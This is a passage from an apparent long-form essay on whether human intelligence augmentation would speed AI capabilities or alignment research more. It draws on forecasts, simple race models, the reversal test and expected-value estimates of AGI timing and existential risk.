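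The thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* involves a much larger loss. One imaginary company has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. The other has 800, none of them better than the median at today's leading companies, and only a week. Both can use the same total computing power, because the second has 50 times as many chips. Hardly anyone would expect the two companies to make equal progress, since 800 people could barely decide what to run on all those chips in a week. This suggests that computing power isn't all that matters.

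### What is known about λ

Nobody seems to have measured λ directly for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu leave it for later work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why λ should be below 1. A second identical car factory produces as many cars as the first, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. He also argues that a field can use only so much research effort productively at any given time. If a field were already at that limit, losing a few researchers would not slow its progress. He thinks most fields in the past had too few researchers to reach the limit, and says that the question has barely been studied.

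Economists have estimated a related number, the returns to research, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts it at 0.825 for computer chess and gives 90% ranges of 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes much of the uncertainty to poor measures of both research input and the resulting progress.

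These estimates can't determine λ, because the returns to research equal λ divided by a second number, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Returns of 1 could mean that both numbers are 0.5 or that both are 1. Losing 10% of researchers slows progress by 5% in the first case and by 10% in the second.

Forecasters therefore choose a value for the exponent. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI might take off used 0.7. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, applies an exponent to software research spending instead of headcount. Its documentation uses values of 0.4 and 0.14 to work out two different settings.

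Companies' spending on researchers provides another clue. Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard economic result: if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how much output changes when the company uses slightly more or less of it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, 10% fewer researchers would reduce total research effort by about 3.5%. If doubling total effort less than doubles progress, as Davidson's 0.7 implies, the λ for people alone is about a third of 0.7, or 0.23. Ten years of progress would then take three months longer with 10% fewer researchers.

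That estimate comes from Epoch AI. Its full range for staff costs, 29% to 49%, gives a delay of roughly three to four months. This rough calculation assumes companies know what their researchers are worth, but it suggests 0.5 is too high for a typical researcher. For someone who earns ten times the average because they contribute ten times as much, the loss would be ten times larger.

### How many researchers there are

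There is no reliable current count of capabilities researchers. Companies' total headcounts also include sales, legal and operations staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish a breakdown.

Estimates of the number of capabilities researchers depend heavily on who counts as one. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that there were plausibly 100,000 machine-learning capabilities researchers in the world and about 300 alignment researchers. The larger number includes academics working on things like medical imaging, most of whom do little to bring AGI closer. Far fewer people, probably thousands, design and train the most advanced models.

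McAleese counted 1,100 people in AI safety, with about 600 doing technical research and 500 working on governance and other non-technical problems. The technical researchers' work includes more than alignment research in the strict sense.

Given these numbers, it matters where the missing people go instead. If 5,000 people were building the most advanced models, 10% of them would be 500. Their absence might slow AI by a few percent, but if they all joined technical safety research, that field would nearly double in size. B2 doesn't require them to do so, and most would probably do something unrelated to AI.

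### When AI does the research

AI systems already do some of the work that capabilities researchers used to do. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that AI companies reported about themselves in 2026. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

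All of these figures come from companies that sell the systems. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, in which technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capabilities with an index from Epoch AI, and calculate that for this to happen, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. If we take the fourfold gain at face value and spread it over those 16 points, it comes to about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15%, the gain would have had to be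 more than ninefold.

They say the calculation is very rough and the effect appears to be growing. While the effect stays below the threshold, sustained acceleration still needs more people or more computing power, so a shortage of researchers can slow AI. Above the threshold, progress would accelerate even if every company stopped hiring.

The effect of losing researchers also depends on whether AI replaces them or makes each one more productive. A company might have 1,000 researchers and AI systems that do the work of 3,000 more. If the AI systems can do everything the people do, losing 100 people removes only 2.5% of the company's research labour. With λ at 0.5, ten years of progress would then take about seven weeks longer. The company could also rent more chips and run more copies of the AI systems.

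Now suppose the AI systems can't do some essential part of the job, such as judging which results to trust, and instead let each person get four times as much done. Losing 100 people still removes 10% of the company's research labour, but each departure now removes as much work as four did before. If human judgement limits progress, more chips won't help, and λ moves towards 1. People with exceptional judgement would then be even more valuable than today.

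The effect of having fewer researchers may change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. If too few people are available for those tasks, abundant AI labour on the others can't fully make up for it. But the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as technology improves, so a company could depend heavily on its researchers for years and then need very few of them.

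People still had an advantage over AI in the summer of 2026. METR (2026) compared the cost of human and AI labour on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each additional 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary tests, AI agents were better value than people only up to a budget of somewhere between $0 and $3,000. The contest has a clear score, which usually suits AI, so people probably have a larger advantage on vaguer problems.

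Augmented children would choose their careers decades from now, though, and AI may have taken over the rest of the work by then.

### New ideas and big training runs

The estimates based on company budgets mostly describe large-scale research. Exploratory research needs few chips and depends more on who does it. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips.

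A missing genius matters more when fewer other people could have had the same idea. Suppose ten people could find an idea, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in any year. The expected wait is about two years, and losing one of them adds less than three months. If only two people could find it, the wait is about ten years, and losing one adds another ten.

History suggests that several people could often have made the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. The list can't show how many discoveries only one person could have made, but it's a reason to doubt that removing one brilliant person usually causes a long delay. Removing most of the people who could have made a discovery could cause one, and a change in what gifted people want to do might remove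 that many.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that large-scale research is more likely than exploratory research to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time, but that exploratory research contributes more to reaching AGI in the long run. Keeping a few brilliant people out of the field would make little difference if scaling up existing ideas is enough to build AGI, but it could delay AGI by years if several deep new ideas are still needed.

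Some ideas are also of little use until there are enough chips to exploit them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If computers won't be big enough to use a discovery for another five years, making the discovery three years later does not delay its use.

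### If the careful people stay away

People who avoid capabilities research because they think it is dangerous are probably more careful than those who join. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of whom are especially careful. If ten researchers leave at random, the careful share stays at about 20%, but if all ten are from the careful group, it falls to 11%. The company slows down by about the same amount either way, but in the second case fewer people are left to object to a reckless decision.

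OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and the company disbanded the team. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left. Losing safety researchers made the company less cautious but did little to slow its capabilities work.

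Leike's complaint also suggests that careful employees don't always have much influence while they stay. Their leaving does little harm to safety if they can't change what a company does, but if they can, even a small loss of caution could outweigh the benefit of the delay. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a less careful workforce raises it to 11%. A three-month delay would have to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point to make up for that, which it would do only if somebody used the time well.

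In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect fewer people to enter the field, and the objection applies to some more than others. Warnings from cleverer people would mostly keep away those who take warnings seriously, while happier childhoods and a richer society could keep careless people away as easily as careful ones.

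## Whether augmentation would speed up dangerous work more than safety work

Even if augmentation changed nobody's choice of career, it would make capabilities researchers better at their work. Benson-Tilsen writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that he had always assumed more intelligence would be good for humanity, but several people then asked him whether augmentation would just supply more smart people to build AGI. The answer depends on how much augmentation would speed up capabilities research compared with alignment research and political efforts to stop AGI.

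### A race between capabilities, alignment and regulation

Suppose that at today's pace, capabilities researchers will build AGI in 30 years, and alignment researchers will need 40 years to work out how to make it safe. Suppose also that governments need 25 years to agree on and enforce a ban, however clever people are. Without augmentation, the ban takes effect five years before anyone could build AGI, and alignment researchers can finish their work while it holds.

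If augmentation makes both kinds of research 1.3 times as fast, starting today, AGI takes about 23 years (30 ÷ 1.3) and alignment about 31 (40 ÷ 1.3). AGI still arrives before alignment is solved, and it now also arrives two years before the ban. In this example, augmentation does serious harm even though it speeds up both kinds of research equally.

Alignment researchers finish first only if:

alignment speed-up ÷ capabilities speed-up > 40 ÷ 30, or 4/3

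If capabilities research goes 1.3 times as fast, alignment research has to go more than 1.73 times as fast.

These numbers are invented, but Benson-Tilsen raises both dangers in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He notes that an equal speed-up would only bring the same outcome sooner. He also worries that AGI researchers could get far enough ahead of regulators to escape them, as tax evaders and media pirates often do.

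He gives several reasons to expect that greater intelligence would do little to help get AGI regulated. Explaining the danger of AGI is mostly legwork. People need time to take in a frightening idea, lawmakers have other things to deal with, and companies lobby against rules they dislike. Nearly everyone campaigners have to persuade is already alive and would get little or no augmentation.

The assumption that intelligence wouldn't help at all is too strong, though. Benson-Tilsen also argues that if augmentation were open to everyone, the majority who don't want anyone to build AGI would get better at enforcing their wishes. Augmented officials might write laws with fewer loopholes, for example. In the model, the ban would take effect just before AGI arrived if governments worked only 9% faster.

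### What the model leaves out

The model assumes the speed-up starts today, but no strongly augmented people exist yet. If they started work in year 20, capabilities researchers would have 10 years of work left and alignment researchers would have 20. Making both groups 1.3 times as fast from then on would bring AGI in year 28, which is still after the ban. But for alignment research to finish first, its speed-up factor would have to be more than twice that of capabilities research. Augmentation that arrives later poses less risk of bringing AGI before the ban, but it can also do less for alignment.

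The model also leaves out any benefit from unfinished alignment work. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a rough guess that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, AGI built after 30 years of alignment research carries a 20% risk. If alignment and capabilities research both went 1.3 times as fast, AGI would arrive in 23 years, but researchers would still have done 30 years' worth of alignment work and the risk would stay at 20%. If alignment research went 1.5 times as fast instead, they would do nearly 35 years' worth and the risk would fall to about 15%. A relative gain smaller than 4/3 would therefore still be worth having.

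Getting to AGI sooner would also leave less time for something else to destroy civilisation first. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the total state risk at about 0.003% a year. Future technologies other than AI, such as engineered pathogens, add about 8% over the century. Seven fewer years of exposure would cut that risk by roughly half a percentage point, but augmentation would probably bring those technologies forward too.

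Comparing when alignment and capabilities research would each finish also misses how they depend on each other. An alignment solution is of little use until somebody builds an AGI with it, and building one takes capabilities advances that a less careful group could use first. Some alignment experiments also have to wait for more advanced systems, because researchers can't yet tell which techniques the first AGI will use.

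Finally, capabilities research might speed up before any augmented person joined it. Benson-Tilsen suggests AI companies might hurry because they feared augmented people would overtake or stop them. Governments might do the same if a rival country had an augmentation programme and wouldn't share it.

### Why capabilities research might gain more

Capabilities researchers can see what current systems do badly, try a change and quickly measure whether it helped. Benson-Tilsen thinks most of the important alignment problems appear only in actual AGIs, so alignment researchers have much less to test their ideas on.

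Ideas about capabilities also combine well. With five training methods, five network designs and five datasets, researchers have 125 combinations to try, and a sixth training method adds another 25. Augmentation would also speed up work in other fields, whose faster chips and better algorithms help capabilities research. These advances are more likely to help someone build a mind of any sort than one with particular aims.

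Progress in alignment more often consists of learning why an approach can't work. Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. Researchers have proved that several families of proof can't settle it, and anyone who doesn't know these results is likely to waste years on one of them. If alignment is similar, newcomers have to learn a great deal before they can help, and many will duplicate one another's work. He says he isn't sure the comparison is accurate.

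Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2013 in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI, or friendly AI, was an early name for aligned AI). As *Economic growth and parallelization of work* restates it, safety work is harder to divide among many people because it depends more on insights that build on one another, and unaligned AI benefits more from raw computing power. Faster economic growth should therefore help capabilities research more than safety research. But one answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites an interview in which Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, appears to reject the idea.

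Even if Yudkowsky is right about growth, his argument doesn't fully apply to augmentation, because growth pays for more researchers while augmentation makes each researcher better. Suppose alignment needs ten insights, each of which takes four years and depends on the one before. Hiring a hundred more people of the same ability might barely shorten the 40 years, but people who needed only two years for each insight would take 20. Trammell similarly lists better "research taste", in addition to more simulated researchers, as a way for AI to speed up research.

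Some alignment work has also become more like capabilities work, as in the 2026 experiments where copies of Claude worked on scored problems in parallel. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends moving the field further in this direction by turning safety problems into benchmarks and splitting them into parts, so that many moderately talented people could match a few exceptional ones. If that worked, capabilities research would lose much of its advantage. But Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen worry mainly about problems that researchers can't yet score, where this approach would work less well.

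### Why alignment research might gain more

Benson-Tilsen's main argument on the other side is that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but making the patient better requires knowing exactly where to cut and what to do afterwards. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get usable power from it. Physicists built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but no power station yet runs on controlled fusion. He thinks it is likewise much easier to make an AI that causes havoc than one that benefits humanity.

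These comparisons support the claim that alignment is harder than building AGI, which is already built into the race model, where alignment takes 40 years and AGI takes 30. They don't show that greater intelligence would speed up alignment more than AGI. A 5,000-piece jigsaw puzzle takes longer than a 500-piece one, but a cleverer person might finish both faster by the same factor.

Augmentation would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research if alignment is limited by ideas that very few people could have, while capabilities research is limited by chips and experiments. Augmented researchers could supply more of those ideas, but they would relieve only part of the shortage of chips and experiments.

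Bostrom reaches a similar view in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, his argument is that developers could create superintelligence by trial and error, but solving alignment might require foresight, planning and mathematical ability, because nobody can learn from a fatal mistake. More intelligent people might also be more likely to see why alignment matters, so cognitive enhancement could be good on balance. The point about foresight is stronger, since Dai's evidence suggests that most very intelligent people do nothing about the danger.

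The same chapter considers brain emulation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, emulations smarter than humans would bring some of the same benefits if they came before other forms of advanced AI. But humanity would then have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one, and it is unclear whether that would be safer overall.

### Many fairly smart people or a few extraordinary ones

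Benson-Tilsen thinks capabilities research can use large numbers of fairly smart people, while alignment research benefits mainly from a few extraordinary ones. If so, whether augmentation speeds up capabilities more than alignment depends on what kind of augmentation people get.

The table compares two kinds, using the race model and the exponent λ, which measures how much extra researchers speed up a field. In this comparison, capabilities research depends on the number of people with IQs above 130, with λ at 0.5. Alignment research depends on the number above 160, with λ at only 0.25 because the work is harder to share. These assumptions are generous to Benson-Tilsen's view. The speed-ups are also assumed to start immediately.

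| | Everyone gains 3 points | 1% of people gain 45 points |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people above 130 | 1.6 times as many | 1.4 times as many |
| Number of people above 160 | 2.3 times as many | 51 times as many |
| Time until AGI | 24 years | 26 years |
| Time until alignment | 33 years | 15 years |
| Time until the ban | 25 years | 25 years |

A small intelligence gain for everyone is worse than a large gain for a few people. The small gain speeds up dangerous work and safety work about equally, and AGI arrives before either the ban or a solution to alignment. The large gain lets alignment researchers finish more than ten years before AGI.

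The good result disappears if capabilities research also depends on extraordinary people. If its speed depended on the number of people above 160, with λ still at 0.5, AGI would arrive in about four years. Benson-Tilsen himself expects augmentation to speed up exploratory capabilities research more than large-scale research. He adds that exploratory research has many small, isolated groups, far more than alignment has, and that a few difficult new ideas might let them combine their efforts.

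Augmentation clearly favours alignment only if scaling up existing ideas is enough to reach AGI and something, such as a pause, holds scaling back for decades. If scaling is enough, companies don't need extraordinary people, but without a delay they will probably reach AGI before any augmented person starts work. If scaling isn't enough, augmented people will have time to contribute, but capabilities research, like alignment, will then be short of rare ideas.

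Today's embryo selection is too weak and too rare to do much harm. If 1% of newborns gained 3 IQ points, the number of people with IQs above 130 would rise by about 0.6%, which in this model would bring AGI forward by about a month.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's quickest answer to worries like these is the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord (*The Reversal Test*, 2006) designed it to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. They cite a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of customers with very reliable service preferred to keep it, and 58% of customers with cheaper, less reliable service preferred to keep theirs. Only about 6% of each group wanted the other group's service.

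The test applies to anything that people could raise or lower. Someone who thinks that either change would be bad is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels can have that property, so the person needs to explain why the present one does. When applied to AI, the test relies on the premise that making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk.

A critic who accepts the race model can say that less intelligence would lower the risk from AI. If both kinds of research went 1.3 times more slowly, AGI would take 39 years, and the ban would arrive 14 years before it instead of five. The test doesn't refute this answer, because the critic isn't claiming that the present level is ideal. Yudkowsky's argument that slower economic growth would be safer has the same form. Hardly anyone would want to make humanity less intelligent, but mostly because it would do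 great damage to medicine, science and everyday life, which is a separate matter from the risk from AI.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or modern technology, but it also faced no risk from AI. At some point between then and now, greater intelligence began to raise that risk. Even greater intelligence might lower it again, but the reversal test gives no way of telling how much more would be needed.

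Another reply is that institutions are adapted to people as they are. Benson-Tilsen lists the objection that society has some ability to regulate dangerous technologies, and that a fast change in intelligence could disrupt this ability before anything replaced it. On this view, a change in either direction could be harmful even if the present level of intelligence is not ideal in itself. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about height, since making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit.

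For intelligence, they answer that society would have to adjust only once, while the benefits would be permanent. That is a good answer when adjusting means rewriting school curricula or tax codes, which are among their examples. It fails if the transition might cause extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit.

The reply about institutions justifies caution about a sudden wave of strongly augmented people much better than it justifies keeping intelligence where it is, because institutions have coped with slow changes. Average IQ scores in many rich countries rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, although psychologists disagree about how much of that was a real gain in intelligence. The reply also depends on governments already having a useful ability to regulate AGI, which in the race model takes them another 25 years to develop.

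The size of the change also matters because Bostrom and Ord's test is less conclusive for very large changes, as they concede in a footnote, and strong augmentation would be a very large change. If the safest average IQ were 110, a gain of 5 points would be an improvement, but a gain of 45 could overshoot badly.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, meant to deal with the costs of adjusting. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors use a safe gene therapy to make up for the loss. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Almost nobody would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would have been good to use the therapy even without the poison.

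The example is persuasive about a modest gain that the whole population shares, but strong augmentation would probably begin by making a small group far more intelligent than everyone else. The example is also about whether people would be better off overall, so someone could refuse to add the poison and still believe that the extra intelligence would bring AGI sooner.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that opponents of enhancement can meet the reversal test's burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think. A thesis, *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, tries to meet Bostrom and Ord's challenge and argues against genetic enhancement. The test works well against a vague feeling that people are already clever enough, but much less well against the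 race model, which gives a specific reason why more intelligence could be dangerous.

### Whether critics should be repairing society

Benson-Tilsen also argues that if making people smarter reliably leads to something bad, society must be "deeply perverse", and anyone who believes this should spend all their time trying to repair it. Most critics of augmentation don't, so he finds the objection a little insincere. He adds that the repair looks so difficult that it might require smarter people.

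Whether critics are sincere has no bearing on whether they are right. Their objection also doesn't require a perverse society, because in the race model AGI would arrive before the ban even if everyone meant well and augmentation helped dangerous work and safety work equally.

People can also reasonably warn against making a problem worse even if they have no idea how to solve it. A pharmacist can say that a drug is dangerous for people with liver disease without devoting her life to curing the disease. And some people are already trying to solve this problem, since anyone campaigning for limits on AGI is trying to change what society does with its most gifted members.

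Benson-Tilsen is right that critics should say what would change their minds. A ban that works should change the mind of a critic who accepts the race model. If augmentation began to speed up research only in year 25, when the ban took effect, alignment researchers would have 15 years of work left but would finish it in under 12. Augmentation would help by shortening the time the ban had to last.

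That order is harder to follow if the repair needs smarter people, as he suggests it may. If society has to become more intelligent before it can control AGI, then for a time it will be more intelligent but still unable to control AGI.

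## Whether augmented people could arrive in time

A child born today who becomes a researcher will start in 15 to 25 years, and no clinic can yet raise a child's IQ by more than a few points, so strongly augmented researchers are unlikely to start work before about 2060. Many forecasters expect AGI much sooner. If they are right, premise A3 (that the researchers arrive in time) is false unless a pause delays AGI.

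### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by AGI. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads. The group forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

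The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives a simple way to reach such a date. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. He thinks a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months, the date would be early 2030. The starting speed-up is uncertain. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2, which it considered an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported 4.

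Brendan Halstead, one of the update's three authors, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The Automated Coder would still fall short of AGI. The group has a later milestone for AI that equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. All these forecasts assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so they don't account for a possible pause. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

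Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. In late July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general" AI was August 2028. Such a system has to pass several tests, including taking a school maths exam and playing an old video game. The median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. That system would have to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as an AI, and assemble a model car.

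The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates for a more demanding milestone. It defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

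The experts' combined figures imply a roughly 53% chance that AGI arrives by 2060. If that is right, the first strongly augmented researchers have almost even odds of starting work before AGI, even without a pause. The AI Futures Project's forecasts would make those odds very poor.

The experts may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. The institute also asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already reported a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group of forecasters had moved its dates for AGI earlier in recent years. It considered none of the groups especially reliable and concluded that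 their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI arriving soon.

### What a head start is worth

A small chance of arriving in time could still be valuable if it might prevent human extinction. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, offers a formula for the benefit of bringing a rescue plan forward by *n* years:

reduction in risk ≈ f × n

Here *f* is today's estimate of the annual probability of an AI catastrophe around the date when the plan would be ready. The head start helps only if the catastrophe would have come between the earlier and later finishing dates. It makes no difference if AGI arrives before both dates, because the plan is too late either way, or after both, because the plan is ready either way.

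Nobody knows how long such a plan would take, so the full version of the formula averages over the possibilities:

reduction in risk = ∫ p(t) × P(catastrophe between t + s₁ and t + s₂) dt

In this version, p(t) is the probability density for the plan taking *t* years, and s₁ and s₂ are the earlier and later starting dates.

Suppose AGI arrives at a constant yearly rate with a median of 12 years, and extra effort makes the plan ready in 40 years instead of 50. AGI would probably arrive long before either date, so the chance that it arrives in any given year around year 45 is only about 0.43%, or about 4.3% over the ten years. If AGI would be fatal half the time and the plan works half the time, the extra effort reduces the risk by a quarter of that, or about 1.1 percentage points. For eight billion people, that is about 88 million lives in expectation.

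The gain depends heavily on when AGI is likely to arrive:

| Median time until AGI | Chance that AGI arrives between years 40 and 50 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.7% | 0.2 points |
| 12 years | 4.4% | 1.1 |
| 24 years | 7.9% | 2.0 |
| 48 years | 7.5% | 1.9 |

The second row gives 4.4% because it uses the exact curve instead of the value at year 45. With a median of six years, about 99% of the probability falls before year 40, and most of the benefit disappears. The gain also stops growing when AGI is very far off, because the plan would often be ready in time without a head start.

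Benson-Tilsen applies the full formula to augmentation. He assumes that the augmented people make no progress for 20 years, followed by ten stages of alignment research that must happen in order and take an average of two years each. Starting the plan in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points if the chance of catastrophe is 5% each year, and by 3.1 points if it is 3%. His rule of thumb is that each year gained lowers the risk by a third to a half of a percentage point.

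Those figures rest on the assumptions that catastrophe is certain without the plan and that the plan does not affect when AGI arrives. The second is doubtful because augmented people might speed up capabilities research. The first is least plausible when AGI comes late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI research becomes fully automated only in 2045, governments and charities will have had longer to notice the danger and spend money on reducing it. AI would probably also improve more slowly then, giving them more time to react. The world would therefore be more likely to avoid an AI takeover without extra help. Augmented researchers would arrive later still, so this argument applies even more strongly to them.

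Benson-Tilsen also admits that speeding up such a plan by five or ten years may not be realistic.

### Whether the short forecasts deserve confidence

In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, with a median arrival date of about 2075. He said these numbers were little more than guesses. He argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that people who confidently expect AGI soon haven't shown that anyone knows how to build it.

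Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI probably needs several more deep ideas about intelligence. Such ideas come from rare thinkers, and often one has to come before the next. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that AGI is now unusually likely to arrive in any given year, because companies are increasing computing power so much faster than before. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument holds only if all the necessary inputs are growing, and the number of original thinkers is growing much more slowly than computing power. He also rejects the argument that AGI must be close because nobody can name an obstacle, since there may be obstacles that nobody has noticed.

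He thinks language models lead people to overestimate progress. Someone who talks sensibly about a branch of mathematics can usually apply it to an unfamiliar problem, so people assume that a model that talks the same way can too. But developers train models to do well on tasks that are short, are easy to score and have many examples, and much of what shows real understanding has none of those features.

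Events since 2023 have weakened this case. The AI Futures Project compared real progress with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development, and found that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The group also cites preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Research taste is close to the kind of judgement Benson-Tilsen thought was missing, although the tests used questions whose answers researchers could check. By 2026 he thought AGI had a substantial chance of arriving within ten years.

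But augmentation can be worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come early. Benson-Tilsen points out that if everyone works only on projects that would help within ten years, nobody prepares for the possibility that AGI takes thirty or fifty. This is a good reason for some people to work on slow projects, though augmentation still has to compete with other ones that don't depend on a child growing up.

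### A pause long enough to matter

In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that if augmented researchers could solve alignment and nobody else could, getting them a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Either change gives them one more year to finish before AGI arrives. A delay is worth slightly more because it also helps every other safety project.

A pause could provide far more time than faster biology. Suppose that, in the example with a median of 12 years, a pause prevents anyone from building AGI for the first 30 years, after which it arrives at the old rate. The chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 would rise to about 25%, and having the plan ready ten years sooner would reduce the risk by about 6 percentage points instead of 1.1.

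Yudkowsky and Soares think a halt to advanced AI development has to come first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that augmentation is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They doubt that even people well beyond Einstein's level could align a superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race, and they think a large number of such people would need years or decades to do it. They therefore want governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI, and they invite opponents of augmentation to support the shutdown and argue about the rest later.

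The halt would have to last decades. If the first strongly augmented children were born in 2036, the 40 years in Benson-Tilsen's model would end in 2076. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends, as the least bad plan it knows, a slowdown by the American and Chinese governments that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A delay until 2076 would be more than four times as long.

A pause also needs to produce progress on alignment, or AI companies will resume work with the same problem unsolved. Augmentation would give governments a reason to expect the world to be better prepared when the pause ends. But ordinary researchers would have the same decades to work on alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to pursue several other approaches as well. If one of these efforts solved the problem first, augmented researchers would no longer be needed for it by the time they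 arrived.

### The cost in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. The launch raises average life expectancy if:

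(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% of its value each year, his formula gives a best wait of about nine years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is only eight months. Waiting for decades makes sense only when the risk is very high and falls slowly. For example, if it starts at 95% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the best wait is 28 years.

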